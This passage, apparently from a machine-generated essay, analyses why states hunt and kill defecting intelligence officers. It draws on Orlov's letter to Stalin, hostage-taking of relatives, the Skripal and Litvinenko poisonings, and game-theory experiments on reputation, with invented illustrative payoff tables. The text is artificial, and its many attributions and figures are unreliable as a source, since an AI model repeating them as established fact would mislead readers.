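However, the purge did not cause mass defection. The Soviet Defectors Database lists 18 intelligence and security officers who defected in 1924–1930, about 2.6 a year, and 8 who defected in 1937–1940, or 2 a year. The six defections within twelve months were well above either rate, but many other officers obeyed their recall orders. Theodore Maly, who discussed his recall with Orlov in Paris, had reason to fear it but went home, and the state executed him.

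Officers also defected after Stalin died in March 1953 and his successors arrested and executed the security chief, Lavrentiy Beria. *Post-Stalin Purge Defectors, 1953–1954* describes ten who defected within thirteen months because they feared another purge. Anyone who had tied their career to Beria's was in danger, even if they were loyal to the new leaders.

### Orlov's letter to Stalin

Orlov's mother and mother-in-law were still in Moscow, and he believed that the NKVD would kill them if he defected. Before he left Paris, he addressed letters to Stalin and to Nikolai Yezhov, the head of the NKVD. He warned that if they took any action against him or his family, he would reveal everything he knew about NKVD operations. He attached two pages of code names of Soviet agents in the West to show how much damage he could do.

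According to RealClearHistory's *Stalin's Secrets in the Spanish Civil War (1936–1939)* (2024), Orlov's biographers John Costello and Oleg Tsarev call this a blackmail threat. They think it led to a tacit agreement that Orlov would keep the secrets and Stalin's agents would leave him and his family alone.

Here the defector was doing the deterring, and like a state that threatens defectors, Orlov had to make his threat believable. If the NKVD killed him, he could no longer reveal anything. If it killed his mother, revealing the secrets would not bring her back, and it would use up the threat that protected his wife and daughter. In a version that Spartacus Educational takes from Gazur, Orlov said he had left an account of Stalin's crimes with a lawyer, who would publish it if the NKVD kidnapped or murdered him or a close relative. That would have made the threat believable, because the lawyer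 could carry it out after Orlov's death and had no relatives in Moscow to protect.

Orlov also had to assure Stalin that he would stay silent if he was left alone, because Stalin had nothing to lose by killing him if he was going to talk anyway. The historian Edvard Radzinsky, quoted by Spartacus Educational, describes Orlov's letter mainly as an offer of silence. Stalin never replied but behaved as if he had accepted the offer.

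A state normally prevents further disclosures by killing a defector early. Orlov's arrangement reversed this, since his death would have released the secrets. Suppose that killing him was worth 10 to Stalin as a warning to others, that the agents he could expose were worth 40, and that his papers had an even chance of surfacing after his death. Killing him would then cost an expected 20, so it would make sense to spare him. If the agents retired or moved until they were worth only 15, the expected cost would be 7.5, and he would be in danger again. (These figures are illustrative.)

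Orlov died of natural causes in 1973, but that is weak evidence that the letter protected him, because he also spent fifteen years in hiding under false names. The Spectator's review of Volodarsky's biography says only that Orlov "claimed" to have sent such a letter. Costello and Tsarev had access to his KGB file, which is better evidence, though the Russian intelligence service sponsored their book and had reasons to build up his reputation.

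His later behaviour fits the bargain fairly well. He published nothing until after Stalin's death, and even then he concealed the names of Soviet agents from American investigators. But in December 1938 he had written to Leon Trotsky, Stalin's exiled rival, to warn him that a close associate of Trotsky's son was an NKVD agent. Orlov posed as an uncle of Lyushkov so that nobody would trace the warning to him, which suggests he was willing to expose an agent if Stalin would blame somebody else.

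Stalin had good reason to keep any such bargain quiet. Officers who heard of it would have learned that they could use secrets to protect themselves, and might have collected names before they left. Officers who knew nothing of the letter could think Orlov had simply hidden well.

### When a defector has nothing left to lose

Orlov kept secrets because he still had people to protect, but a defector whom the state has already condemned to death has no such reason to stay silent.

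The economist George Stigler described the general problem in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970). A thief who will lose a hand for stealing five dollars might as well steal five thousand. *Marginal deterrence* means making the penalty rise with the harm, so that people who break the law still have a reason to do less damage.

A state might catch and kill three in ten of the officers who leave, whether or not they talk. If being killed counts as a loss of 100 and the adversary offers a reward worth 20 for their secrets, they will talk, because talking adds nothing to the danger. If the state instead killed one in ten of those who kept quiet and four in ten of those who talked, talking would add an expected loss of 30, and they would keep quiet. With these figures, the same officers leave under both policies, those for whom a new life abroad is worth more than 10, but they reveal their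 secrets only under the first.

A state may be unable to tell which defectors have talked, because intelligence services question them in private. Soviet courts made little distinction anyway between those who had talked and those who hadn't when they sentenced defectors to death in absentia.

The diplomat Fyodor Raskolnikov refused to return to Moscow in 1938. In 1939, after the Soviet government had declared him an outlaw, he wrote an open letter accusing Stalin of suppressing discontent "by force and terror". The timing fits Stigler's argument, though Raskolnikov might have spoken out anyway.

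Death sentences also hindered the KGB's efforts to lure defectors home. Defectors have good reason to doubt a promise of mercy, because the state can still shoot them once they return. The state can make the promise more credible by visibly sparing people who come back, but, as with an amnesty, its own officers may then be less afraid to defect.

Some defectors did return. Riehle notes that Artush Hovanesyan, the KGB officer who brought the 1969 wanted list to the West, went back after about a year, probably because he had trouble adjusting to America. Oleg Tumanov, a sailor who had jumped ship in 1965, returned in 1986, and the Soviet Union used him in propaganda against the United States. The KGB had recruited Tumanov long before he went home, so he had more to offer than most defectors.

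In the 1980s the KGB also closed the files of many people on its 1979 list, including the dancer Rudolf Nureyev, who was still alive. But officials recorded this by hand in a secret book, and the closures could not persuade defectors who never heard about them to come home or keep quiet.

The attack on Sergei Skripal made Russian promises harder to trust. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Moscow Rules* quotes the historian Yuri Felshtinsky, who thinks that the Russian services had to release Skripal in the 2010 exchange and resolved to kill him at the first opportunity. Felshtinsky is guessing at their motives, but whatever the motive was, officers can see that Skripal's pardon didn't protect him.

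### Relatives as hostages

A state can usually reach a defector's family even when it can't reach the defector. Soviet law allowed the authorities to imprison or exile a traitor's immediate relatives. Orlov told the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee that he had been preparing to break with communism for several years while his mother and mother-in-law were in Moscow.

Holding relatives hostage can restore a threat that a purge has destroyed, but only if loyalty keeps them safe. The officer in the earlier example would gain 20 by leaving, but might count the suffering of relatives as a further loss of 50. If the state punishes the relatives of eight defectors in ten, leaving carries an additional expected loss of 40.

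| Situation (illustrative) | Expected loss from leaving | Expected loss from staying | Difference | The officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purge, relatives safe | 30 | 0 | 30 | Stays |
| Purge, relatives safe | 30 | 40 | −10 | Leaves |
| Purge, relatives suffer only if the officer leaves | 70 | 40 | 30 | Stays |
| Purge, relatives also suffer if the purge takes the officer | 70 | 56 | 14 | Leaves |

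In the last row, the officer has a 0.4 probability of being purged, and if that happens, the relatives have a 0.8 probability of suffering too. This adds 16 to the expected loss from staying. Stalin's purge fits this case because it also threatened officers' families.

Officers also had reason to doubt Stalin's promises about families. According to Spartacus Educational, which relies partly on Orlov, the old Bolsheviks Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev agreed in 1936 to confess at a public trial if Stalin spared their lives and left their families alone. Stalin had both men shot after the trial and later had two of Kamenev's sons shot.

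A defector's relatives are useful to the state as hostages only while they are alive and the defector still hopes to protect them. The KGB checked relatives' letters for clues to a defector's whereabouts and used relatives as bait. A state that kills them can no longer use them in either way, and it removes one of the defector's last reasons to keep quiet.

The threat is also weakest against officers who have their families with them. Reiss and Orlov both had a wife and child abroad. A state can keep families at home when it posts officers overseas, but doing so shows the officers that it doesn't trust them.

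### Spying from inside instead

An officer who is afraid to defect can instead stay and inform, which can do the state more damage. In Just Security's *Defectors Provide Immediate Gratification, But Spies Change History*, a former CIA officer explains that a defector's secrets go out of date, and that Russian counterintelligence works out what the defector knew and repairs the damage. An informant keeps supplying new secrets, and the state doesn't know what to repair, so the CIA's first aim with a volunteer is to persuade them to go back to work.

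Suppose an officer would gain 50 by defecting or 40 by informing, faces a 30 percent chance of death either way, and counts death as a loss of 100. Defecting is then worth 20 and informing 10, so the officer defects. If the state doubles its killings abroad, the risk of defecting rises to 60 percent and its value falls to −10. Informing is still worth 10, so the officer informs instead. If a defector does 30 in damage to the state once and an informant does 10 a year, the state is worse off once the informant has lasted more than three years.

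The state could avoid this by catching more than four in ten informants, which would make informing a bad choice too. A state that hunts defectors therefore also needs good counterintelligence at home.

It's uncertain how often fear of defecting turns people into informants. Oleg Penkovsky and Adolf Tolkachev, two of the CIA's most valuable Soviet sources, turned down suggestions to leave even when they seemed to be in danger. A Just Security contributor has known other sources who felt that leaving would mean abandoning their people and their cause. A state can also punish an informant on its own territory more easily than a defector abroad, so fear alone should often favour leaving.

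Closed borders may matter more. When the KGB officer Victor Sheymov wanted to defect from Moscow, he had to prove his worth to the CIA before it would risk smuggling him and his family out in 1980. Someone who can walk into a foreign embassy while on holiday abroad doesn't have to earn an escape. Riehle notes that Russia has restricted foreign travel by state security employees since 2010, and that in 2019 the lower house of parliament approved a bill to keep former employees in the country for up to five years. Such rules make defection harder, but they also give someone determined to leave a reason to spy first.

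### Would selective punishment avoid this?

In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), Stathis Kalyvas distinguishes two ways armed groups choose victims. *Selective* violence targets individuals for what they are thought to have done. *Indiscriminate* violence targets people for belonging to a group, such as the residents of a village. People can avoid selective violence by obeying, but obedience doesn't protect them from indiscriminate violence, so they may join the other side if it can protect them.

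Reiss's killing was selective, but the purge around it was much closer to indiscriminate. Riehle notes that when the purge eliminated a senior officer, that officer's associates immediately came under suspicion. An officer who had once worked for a purged chief could do nothing to avoid this suspicion.

Kalyvas's condition about protection also helps explain why so few people fled. Most victims lived inside the Soviet Union and had no way out. Orlov thought Lyushkov got across the border only because he commanded the troops who guarded it. Indiscriminate killing was most likely to cause defections among officers already abroad, who also knew some of the most valuable secrets.

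A defender of deterrence can accept all this and blame the purges. If a state kills only people who have really defected, and everyone knows it, p₀ stays near zero and loyal officers have no reason to run. The state could then threaten quiet defectors less than talkative ones and leave relatives alone unless someone defects. The Soviet record partly supports this reply. Defections fell sharply after 1930, and *Soviet Defectors* (2020) treats the wave of 1953–54 as a brief anomaly in another decline. *Post-Stalin Purge Defectors* links that later decline to renewed enforcement of the rules against defection from the 1930s. But tighter control over who could travel, rather than the threat of death, might have reduced defections.

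Even a perfectly selective state could push people towards informing if officers misread its killings as a threat to everyone. Suppose an officer thinks defecting carries a 30 percent chance of death and staying a 5 percent chance. If death counts as a loss of 100, defecting adds an expected loss of 25. The state then kills a defector. The officer now puts the risk of defecting at 40 percent, but also decides that a leader who orders such killings is dangerous to everybody, and raises the risk of staying to 20 percent. Defecting now adds an expected loss of only 20, so an officer who would gain 22 by defecting would have stayed before the killing but leaves after it.

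## Are these killings warnings or revenge?

An officer who sees a killing as a sign that the leader is dangerous to everyone is guessing at the leader's motive. Scholars who study the Russian cases also have to guess, and they disagree about whether Moscow kills former officers to frighten others or only for revenge.

### Murder as theatre

In *Unforgiven*, Gioe, Goodman and Frey (2019) describe the poisoning of Sergei Skripal as *theatrical murder*, a killing made conspicuous so that other people feel threatened. They think it warned anyone else who might consider disloyalty.

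About two weeks after the attack, Gioe and Goodman (2018) argued in *Russian intelligence and the long arm of vengeance* that any thug can use a gun, whereas an exotic poison pits a whole state against one person and makes that person's situation look hopeless. The victim may also suffer in public, as Litvinenko did when he was photographed in his hospital bed.

They argue that Russia attacked in 2018 because it had an opportunity. Britain's domestic security service, MI5, had moved staff from watching hostile states to stopping jihadist attacks. Britain had also reacted mildly to Russia's actions in Ukraine in 2014, so Putin could expect a mild reaction to the killing of a spy. Opportunity may explain the timing, but a leader acting in anger would also wait for a safe moment, so the timing doesn't show whether the motive was warning or revenge.

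Gioe and Goodman also call the attack vengeance, and they think Putin wanted others to see him take it. The Conversation's *Alexei Navalny poisoning*, about the 2020 attack on the Russian opposition leader, similarly argues that hiding a readiness for vengeance would defeat its purpose.

Adrian Hänni and Miguel Grossmann also see theatrical murder in the Litvinenko and Skripal cases. According to Harnisch's summary in *When Defiance Turns into Violence*, they consider it new under Putin because the public killings differ from the way Soviet services killed defectors. The Insider's *A global kill list* instead describes Putin as reviving an old KGB practice of intimidating exiles and showing the world that Moscow would cross borders to reach them.

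The two sides are partly talking about different things. Moscow has hunted exiles for a century, and Hänni himself thinks the KGB killed defectors mainly to warn serving officers. Letting the foreign public see who did it may be new. But only two attacks on former officers clearly support this claim, and the people who planned Litvinenko's poisoning may have hoped that nobody would identify the polonium.

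### Visible by mistake

A killing is meant as a warning only if the state expected others to learn of it. Riehle (2024), in *Ignorance, indifference, or incompetence*, gives three possible reasons why other countries so often trace covert actions to Russia. Russia's leaders may misjudge how foreigners will react, they may not care who finds out or may even want to send a message, or its officers may make mistakes.

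Riehle thinks Moscow did not foresee that so many countries would expel its officials over the Skripal poisoning. The Moscow Times (2018) similarly judged that Russia had probably expected investigators to identify the attackers but had not expected the expulsions. This only slightly weakens the theatrical view, since a government can send a message deliberately and still underestimate how other countries will react.

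Incompetence is a more serious rival explanation. Harnisch argues that, because Russian services have worked more carefully elsewhere, the men who discarded the bottle of Novichok either saw no need to hide their actions or wanted investigators to find evidence. But Riehle notes that the GRU gave its operatives consecutively numbered passports for nearly a decade. Two of the Skripal attackers had them, and so did Olga Kolobova, a GRU officer who had spent eight years in Italy under a false identity. She fled soon after the two men appeared on television. The GRU had no reason to endanger a hidden spy to send a message, so the passports were almost certainly a blunder, and the bottle may have been one too.

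### A study of 99 alleged cases

Kiril Avramov, Erica Buckland, Adam Hanzel and Jon Mitchell compare explanations for a larger set of cases, 99 alleged Russian state killings since the end of the Soviet Union, in a chapter of the book that Trenta and Avramov edited. They conclude that the killings are mainly retaliation and have little to do with sending a message.

*Crossing the “Red Lines”*, by Avramov, Buckland and colleagues, uses *analysis of competing hypotheses*, a method from intelligence work. As they describe it, a small team thinks of several explanations, lists the significant evidence, and marks each item as consistent with each explanation, inconsistent with it or not applicable. The team then chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it. Counting evidence in favour would be less useful, because a single fact often fits every explanation.

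In this invented example, each inconsistency scores one point against an explanation.

| Evidence about one death | Warning | Revenge | Private quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim had accused the leader of a crime | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The killers disguised the death as suicide | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The poison came from a state laboratory | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total against | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Revenge fits the evidence better than warning does, but partly because a vengeful leader might kill either openly or secretly, so neither kind of killing counts against it. A leader who wants to warn others has to let somebody find out, so every hidden killing counts against warning.

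Comparing probabilities would be fairer to the two explanations than counting inconsistencies. Suppose that states make 90 percent of their killings visible if they want to warn, and 50 percent if they want revenge. A visible killing then favours warning by 1.8 to 1, and a hidden one favours revenge by 5 to 1. Three visible killings and one hidden one would together slightly favour warning, by about 1.2 to 1. Counting inconsistencies would still favour revenge, because it would count the hidden killing against warning and the visible ones against neither explanation.

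Avramov and his co-authors recognised that the method does not protect analysts from their own biases, so they added Bayesian steps and reassessed each piece of evidence as new evidence came in. This should help, but the analysts still had to judge the probabilities themselves.

Bias in the choice of cases is harder to correct. People suspect Moscow of a death partly because the victim had offended Moscow. Most victims on a list of suspected Russian killings will therefore have offended Moscow, and nearly all the deaths will look like retaliation, including any that were accidents.

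Harnisch's appendix, a separate list that draws on earlier compilations, shows how doubtful such cases can be. Its 105 post-Soviet entries include the airliner MH17 and the staged murder of the journalist Arkady Babchenko. Only about five entries concern former Russian intelligence officers who had defected or spied for the West. Of these, Sergei Tretyakov probably died of natural causes, and Harnisch notes that the reported death of Aleksandr Poteyev may have been disinformation. Oleg Gordievsky said he had been poisoned in 2007, but British intelligence considered the claim unfounded.

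Defectors are not among the most common targets in the Avramov study either. Its largest groups are 19 oligarchs and other senior economic figures, 14 senior military commanders, 13 critics or dissidents and 13 political opponents. If, hypothetically, five of the 99 victims were defectors and Russia killed all five as a warning, the study could still be right that most of the killings were retaliation.

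One of the paper's findings weakens the theatrical view. Shootings tend to happen closer to Russia, while poisonings are spread more evenly, and the paper attributes this partly to convenience. If planners choose a weapon because it suits the place, an unusual weapon is weaker evidence that they wanted to send a message.

"Retaliation" in this research also covers more than anger. Trenta and Avramov describe a regime that escalates from harassment to killing as a person comes to seem more threatening. RUSI, a British defence think tank, likewise holds that Russia mainly kills people it sees as grave threats to the regime. A leader could order such a killing calmly, so evidence that it wasn't meant as a warning doesn't necessarily show that it was done in anger.

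### Wounded status

Harnisch explains the emotions differently. In *defiant political murder*, a ruler who feels that others have denied him or his country proper rank kills one of his own citizens abroad to restore his pride. The victim may be no danger to him. By breaking another country's law on its soil, the ruler shows that its rules don't bind him.

According to Harnisch, such murders follow a long history of complaints about humiliation, and the ruler often gloats afterwards. The circumstances point to the culprit but are not enough to convict anyone. The killers also choose a public and disproportionate method, which Harnisch takes as a sign that revenge mattered more than prevention.

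That last inference is weak, because a ruler who wanted to prevent further defections would also choose publicity. The account is more useful for explaining why a ruler might want foreign governments to recognise a killing as his, even though his own officers would have understood a quieter one.

Harnisch also applies the idea to North Korea. In February 2017 two women, guided by North Korean agents, attacked Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of the country's leader, with the nerve agent VX at Kuala Lumpur airport. He died on the way to hospital. Weeks earlier, Donald Trump, then US president-elect, had declared that North Korea would not get a missile able to reach the United States. Harnisch reads the attack mainly as a demonstration to Washington that North Korea had weapons of mass destruction and would use them.

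But Harnisch mentions that the agents had used the two women in a similar situation several months earlier, so the plan may well have predated the quarrel with Trump. Kim Jong-nam was a possible rival for power and reportedly met a CIA agent days before he died. Either would give his half-brother a reason to kill him unrelated to status.

### Anger can make a threat believable

Revenge may deter as well as a deliberate warning does. In the reputation models, deterrence depends on observers suspecting that the state is a "committed type", one that always retaliates, and a leader who hates traitors fits that description.

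Suppose killing a defector does 3 units of diplomatic damage. A leader who only wants to warn others will kill if the warning is worth more than 3. This leader spares the last defector because nobody is left to warn, and the threat unravels as it did in the ten-person game. A leader who values revenge at 5 kills the last defector too. Everyone can foresee this, so the threat doesn't unravel.

The economist Robert Frank developed this idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) summarises his argument that anger makes people punish a cheat even when a calm calculation shows that it is not worth doing. Frank began the book with the Hatfields' massacre of members of the McCoy family. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* points out that no purely rational person would pursue such a feud. Yet people who know that a family will pursue one have good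 reason not to provoke that family. Another economist, Jack Hirshleifer, expressed the same idea in the title of a 1987 paper, *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*.

Frank claims that emotions evolved because they stop people from going back on threats and promises. In *Emotions as strategic signals*, Ross and Dumouchel (2004) doubt how much of this theory survives once its game theory is rejected. They argue that it relies on the philosopher David Gauthier's idea of *constrained maximisation*, roughly that a rational person can adopt a rule of cooperating and follow it even when breaking it would benefit them more. Critics have seriously weakened that idea. The objection matters less for explaining the killing of defectors, because the reputation models require only that people suspect some leaders want revenge, whatever the origin of that desire.

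Anger is still an imperfect substitute for a policy of deterrence, because an angry leader may be content with a secret killing. An angry leader will also spare a defector if the diplomatic damage outweighs the value of revenge. If the damage rises from 3 to 7, the leader who values revenge at 5 lets the defector live.

The motive may also be personal anger. A few months before he died, Litvinenko had published an insulting sexual allegation about Putin, and Harnisch thinks such grievances may have influenced who was killed, or when, in some cases. A leader acting out of personal anger might spare defectors who stayed quiet, but a state that killed to deter others would have reason to kill them too, as long as their former colleagues heard about it.

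Officers cannot tell from a leader's words whether the leader is really angry, because a calculating leader gains by seeming furious. In 2019 Putin told the *Financial Times* that treason was the gravest possible crime and that traitors must be punished, though he added that he was not endorsing what had happened in Salisbury. He might have said this out of anger or calculation.

### What would tell the motives apart

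Even if both motives deter, they lead to different predictions about whom a state will kill next and how it will respond to penalties.

| | Warning | Revenge | Wounded status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Defectors whom serving officers know about, including quiet ones | People who did the most harm or gave the most personal offence | Citizens sheltered by a government that the leader thinks has humiliated the state |
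| Timing | Soon after a defection, or when more seem likely | Whenever there is a chance, even decades later | After a foreign insult or during a quarrel |
| Visibility | Officers have to find out, but foreigners need not | Nobody has to find out | Foreign governments have to recognise who did it |
| Response to heavier penalties | Fewer killings, or warnings kept inside the service | Better-hidden killings, until the penalty outweighs the anger | More defiance, because a penalty is another insult |

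Andropov's decision to leave old defectors alone and look for recent ones fits warning better than revenge. A long delay before an attack, however, is poor evidence for choosing between the two motives, because either can explain it. Skripal was attacked eight years after his release, which seems to fit revenge better, but Gioe and Goodman take the delay as part of a warning that betrayal has no time limit.

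Whether a state hides a killing from its own officers is more informative. If it hides the killing from foreigners but tells its officers, as the Stasi did with the Krügers, it is probably warning them. A killing hidden from the officers as well, as Werner Teske's seems to have been, can hardly have been meant as a warning.

How a state responds to penalties could also help test these theories, particularly the theory of wounded status, the only one that predicts a punished state might become more brazen. After the Salisbury expulsions, a Russian agent shot a former Chechen commander in Berlin in 2019, and the FSB poisoned Alexei Navalny with Novichok inside Russia in 2020. The authorities then let Navalny go to Germany for treatment, and Riehle notes that doctors there were sure to detect the poison. The expulsions clearly did not stop such attacks, and using Novichok again looks defiant.

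However, a calculating government might also have carried on. *Assassination an increasingly uninhibited instrument of power*, from the French military research institute IRSEM, finds that most of the political and diplomatic repercussions of the killings it examined seem to fade with time. If Moscow expected the same, the expulsions may have given it little reason to stop. Similarly, Matthew Levitt's study of Iranian plots from 1979 to 2021, which Trenta and Avramov summarise, found that Iran plotted killings and abductions abroad even when they could have undermined its nuclear negotiations. Iran was therefore not easily put off, but a government could ignore such risks either out of hatred or because it valued deterrence highly.

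A change of leader would be a better test, because a service can keep a policy of deterrence for generations, while a leader's personal anger stops guiding it once they leave office. If a new leader with no grudge kept hunting people who had betrayed the old one, the killings would look more like policy. Putin has dominated Russian politics since 2000, so the recent Russian cases cannot yet be tested this way.

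## Is there evidence that the killings deter?

A killing can frighten other officers whatever the leader's motive was. But it is hard to find out how many it has kept loyal, because an officer who considered defecting and decided against it has good reason never to mention it.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

Defectors can describe their fears, but the threat of retaliation did not stop them. The officers it did stop are still in the service, where researchers cannot interview them or tell them apart from colleagues who never wanted to leave.

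Counting defections before and after a killing doesn't solve this, because a state has most reason to kill when many people are leaving. Suppose 10 officers defect in a normal year, and a lost war raises the number who want to leave to 20. The state kills a defector, which deters five of them, so 15 leave. The killing has cut defections by a quarter, but they are still 50 percent higher than in a normal year. If anger about the war then fades and 10 people leave the following year, the state can claim that its warning worked, although the number would have fallen anyway.

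The number of defections is also small. A service that loses four officers a year on average will lose two or fewer in about one year in four by chance alone. Even if a killing halved the rate, detecting the drop would take years of records, during which the leader, the border controls and the pay might also change.

Both sides also hide what they know. The adversary conceals its informants, often for decades, and the state may conceal an execution, as East Germany concealed Werner Teske's. Historians' access to records depends partly on luck. Ukraine's security service has declassified the KGB's 1979 wanted list. But when somebody requested the 1969 edition from the CIA and the FBI under American freedom of information law, both replied that they didn't have it, although Riehle notes that the CIA had already released information from it.

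### Reputation in the laboratory

Experimenters can avoid most of these problems because they set the payoffs and see every choice, including decisions to hold back. In *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, Camerer and Weigelt (1988) tested Kreps and Wilson's theory with a lending game. One borrower meets eight lenders in turn. Each lender decides whether to lend, the borrower repays or defaults on any loan, and later lenders know what happened. Most borrowers earn more in a single round by defaulting, but a few earn more by repaying. A borrower who would rather default can therefore repay the early lenders to look like one who prefers to repay, just as an uncommitted state can punish early defectors to look committed.

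After many repetitions, people did roughly what the theory predicts. Borrowers repaid at first and defaulted more often towards the end, though they kept repaying for longer than the theory predicts. Camerer and Weigelt found that this behaviour would be rational if lenders held what they called a "homemade" belief, privately adding 17 percentage points to the stated chance that the borrower preferred to repay.

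In the earlier example of ten people who might defect, the same addition would raise the belief that the state is committed from 0.05 to 0.22, which would keep the first eight people loyal instead of the first six. People may therefore fear a state more than the known facts justify, simply because they doubt that anyone is as calculating as the theory assumes.

The figure of 17 points varies between experiments. Other economists repeated the experiment with the same payoffs and got similar results. When they changed the borrower's payoffs, people changed their behaviour, but not in the direction the theory predicts. Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, fitted several amended versions of the theory to data from such experiments. Some fitted well, but the amount of correction each needed varied from one experiment to the next.

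Schmidt also proposed a version in which players believe that any choice can go wrong by accident, as when a borrower's cheque gets lost in the post. One missed payment then doesn't prove that the borrower chose not to pay, and a lender may forgive a borrower with a good record. Similarly, one surviving defector need not ruin a state's reputation for retaliation.

Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, tested the chain-store game with one monopolist facing eight possible entrants. "Weak" monopolists earned more in any single round by giving way, while "strong" ones always did better by fighting. Weak monopolists often fought the early entrants, even in sessions where the experimenters had created no strong monopolists for them to imitate. A player can apparently build a reputation for toughness even when no player is actually committed to fighting. But Jung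 and his co-authors also rejected several of Kreps and Wilson's more detailed predictions.

### Four challengers or eight

According to the theory, a reputation is worth more to a state that can use it more often. In *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, Tingley and Walter (2011) tested this at Princeton University by having each defender face either four or eight challengers. They told the challengers that each defender had a one-in-three chance of being committed to fighting.

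An uncommitted defender earned 300 points when a challenger stayed out, 160 for giving way and 70 for fighting. Fighting therefore lost 90 points in that round and gained 140 in the next if it kept the next challenger out. Fighting breaks even if the next challenger stays out 64 percent of the time, so the theory predicts that 36 percent of challengers enter in the rounds where uncommitted defenders sometimes bluff.

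| Situation (no defender has yet given way) | Theory | What the students did |
|---|---|---|
| First of four challengers | 36 percent enter | More than 80 percent entered |
| First of eight challengers | None enter | Most entered |
| Uncommitted defender facing the first of eight | Always fights | Most gave way, and about half still did after practice |
| Uncommitted defender near the end | Gives way more and more often | Went on fighting until the second-last round |

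Reputation did deter challengers, but later than predicted. From about the third round, most challengers stayed away from defenders who had never given way, while those who had given way faced more challenges. Defenders who fought the first challenger earned less in that round but more in later rounds.

The students also seem to have fought to influence other players. When Tingley and Walter ran a one-round version, which left nobody to influence afterward, uncommitted defenders chose to fight just 8 percent of the time.

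The number of challengers mattered much less than the theory predicts. In the first round, defenders who had eight challengers to face fought less often, by 24 percentage points, than defenders who had four. If leaders behave like these students, a state with few secrets to guard may be as ready to kill as one with many.

Nearly half of the defenders never tried to build a reputation. One advised future players to "pick whatever option gives you 160 every time." Others kept fighting when there was hardly anybody left to deter, perhaps because they misunderstood the game or disliked looking weak. Challengers seem to have expected both kinds of behaviour. Leaders may be similarly varied, which an officer trying to predict one has to consider. Some may never think of punishing one defector to warn the next, and others may punish long after it has stopped being useful.

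*Strategic Teaching*, research covering 28 sessions of lending and market-entry games, offers another explanation for the mismatch with theory. In *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information*, the observers learn from experience instead of reasoning backwards from the end, and some far-sighted players exploit this by teaching them what to expect. This model fits the data much better than the standard theory. If officers learn the same way, a threat the state never carries out will gradually lose its force, and the state may have to make an example of someone in each generation.

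All these results come from conditions that favour deterrence. Every player knew exactly what each defender had done and to whom, whereas an officer may have to guess whether a death was a killing. The stakes were also tiny. Students earned two dollars for 4,000 points, so fighting instead of giving way cost a student about four and a half cents. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) think the extreme simplicity of the design used by Jung and colleagues greatly limits what it can show about real markets, and real intelligence services differ even more from the laboratory. The experiments are good evidence that people infer toughness from past behaviour they can see clearly, but can't show how many officers have stayed loyal out of fear.

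### Do governments judge each other by the past?

Political scientists have looked for the same effect among real leaders and disagree about whether it exists. Barbara Walter's *Reputation and Civil War* (2009) examines governments facing several ethnic groups that might each demand independence, the situation most like facing a series of potential defectors. Walter found that governments with more such groups were less willing to make concessions to any one of them, and that a reputation for toughness could deter later separatists.

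Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) argues against the importance of reputation. Mercer thinks people explain behaviour they dislike by the other side's character and behaviour they welcome by its circumstances. If a rival stands firm, they conclude that it is resolute, but if it backs down, they conclude that it had no choice this time. On this view, a rival seldom gets a reputation for weakness, and a government that fights only to avoid one is wasting lives.

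Mercer's theory implies, though, that potential defectors will explain events in a way that strengthens the state's reputation for ruthlessness. An officer who hopes to leave dislikes killings and is glad when defectors survive, so the theory predicts that the officer will blame each killing on the state's ruthlessness and attribute each survival to luck or good protection. A state could then keep a frightening reputation with very few killings, and more of them would add little to it.

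In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press studied how leaders judged their opponents in crises such as those before the Second World War and over Berlin from 1958 to 1961. Press concluded that they looked at the opponent's present power and interests and paid little attention to whether it had kept its word before. An officer considering defection who reasoned this way would ask whether the state could reach him and whether it would care enough to try. A clerk whose secrets will be out of date in six months might therefore feel safe even if the state had poisoned many colonels who defected.

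But governments can count an opponent's tanks, while officers have few ways to judge their own state's reach abroad except by its past killings. Those killings can therefore matter even if Press is right.

*Revisiting Reputation* (2015), by Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo, argues that reputation matters. Using records of many international disputes, it finds that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges afterwards. It also explains why studies of individual crises could miss this. A government that takes a rival's reputation seriously may never start a crisis with it, so the crises available for study involve challengers who took their rival's reputation less seriously. Interviews with defectors similarly leave out people who were too frightened to defect. The paper's statistics can't completely rule out that some countries both backed down and attracted challenges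 because they were weak.

This research applies best to defectors where the situations are most alike. Tingley and Walter define a reputation for resolve as the belief that a player who fought before will fight again "given a sufficiently similar situation". Defections by intelligence officers are much alike, whereas a crisis over Berlin differs greatly from a war in Korea. But officers may have only rumours about what happened to a colleague, while governments and separatist movements usually know whether an earlier challenger got its way.

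### What the KGB's wanted lists imply

The KGB gave its wanted lists to its stations around the world. An entry could include a physical description, last known whereabouts, the names of relatives and any court sentence. Riehle estimates that the 1969 edition had about 2,000 entries, compared with 800 in 1979. Of those 800, 585 had been in the earlier edition and only 215 were new. The KGB wanted 318 of the 585 for working with German forces in the Second World War, so a good part of the 1979 list concerned crimes more than thirty years old.

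Most of the death sentences in the 1979 edition were also old, and Soviet courts had passed such sentences most often in the last four years of Stalin's life.

Far fewer people are known to have been killed than were sentenced. Even if all eight victims that Oleg Kalugin knew of had been on the 1969 list, they would have made up 0.4 percent of the people on it. The share of condemned people whom the KGB killed was probably lower than the earlier figure of just under 4 percent, because that figure counted only the condemned people in a copy with less than a quarter of the entries.

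An officer who would gain 20 by defecting and lose 100 if killed stays only if the chance of being killed seems higher than 20 percent. That is fifty times 0.4 percent, and more than five times the higher figure. If fear of assassination kept many such people loyal, they greatly overestimated the danger.

The killings may well have deterred people from defecting. People judge a risk partly by the cases they can remember, and a murdered defector is easier to remember than one who lives quietly. An officer who has heard of ten defectors, three of whom died violently, might put the risk at 30 percent. If another 90 defectors are living quietly and the officer has never heard of them, the true figure is 3 percent.

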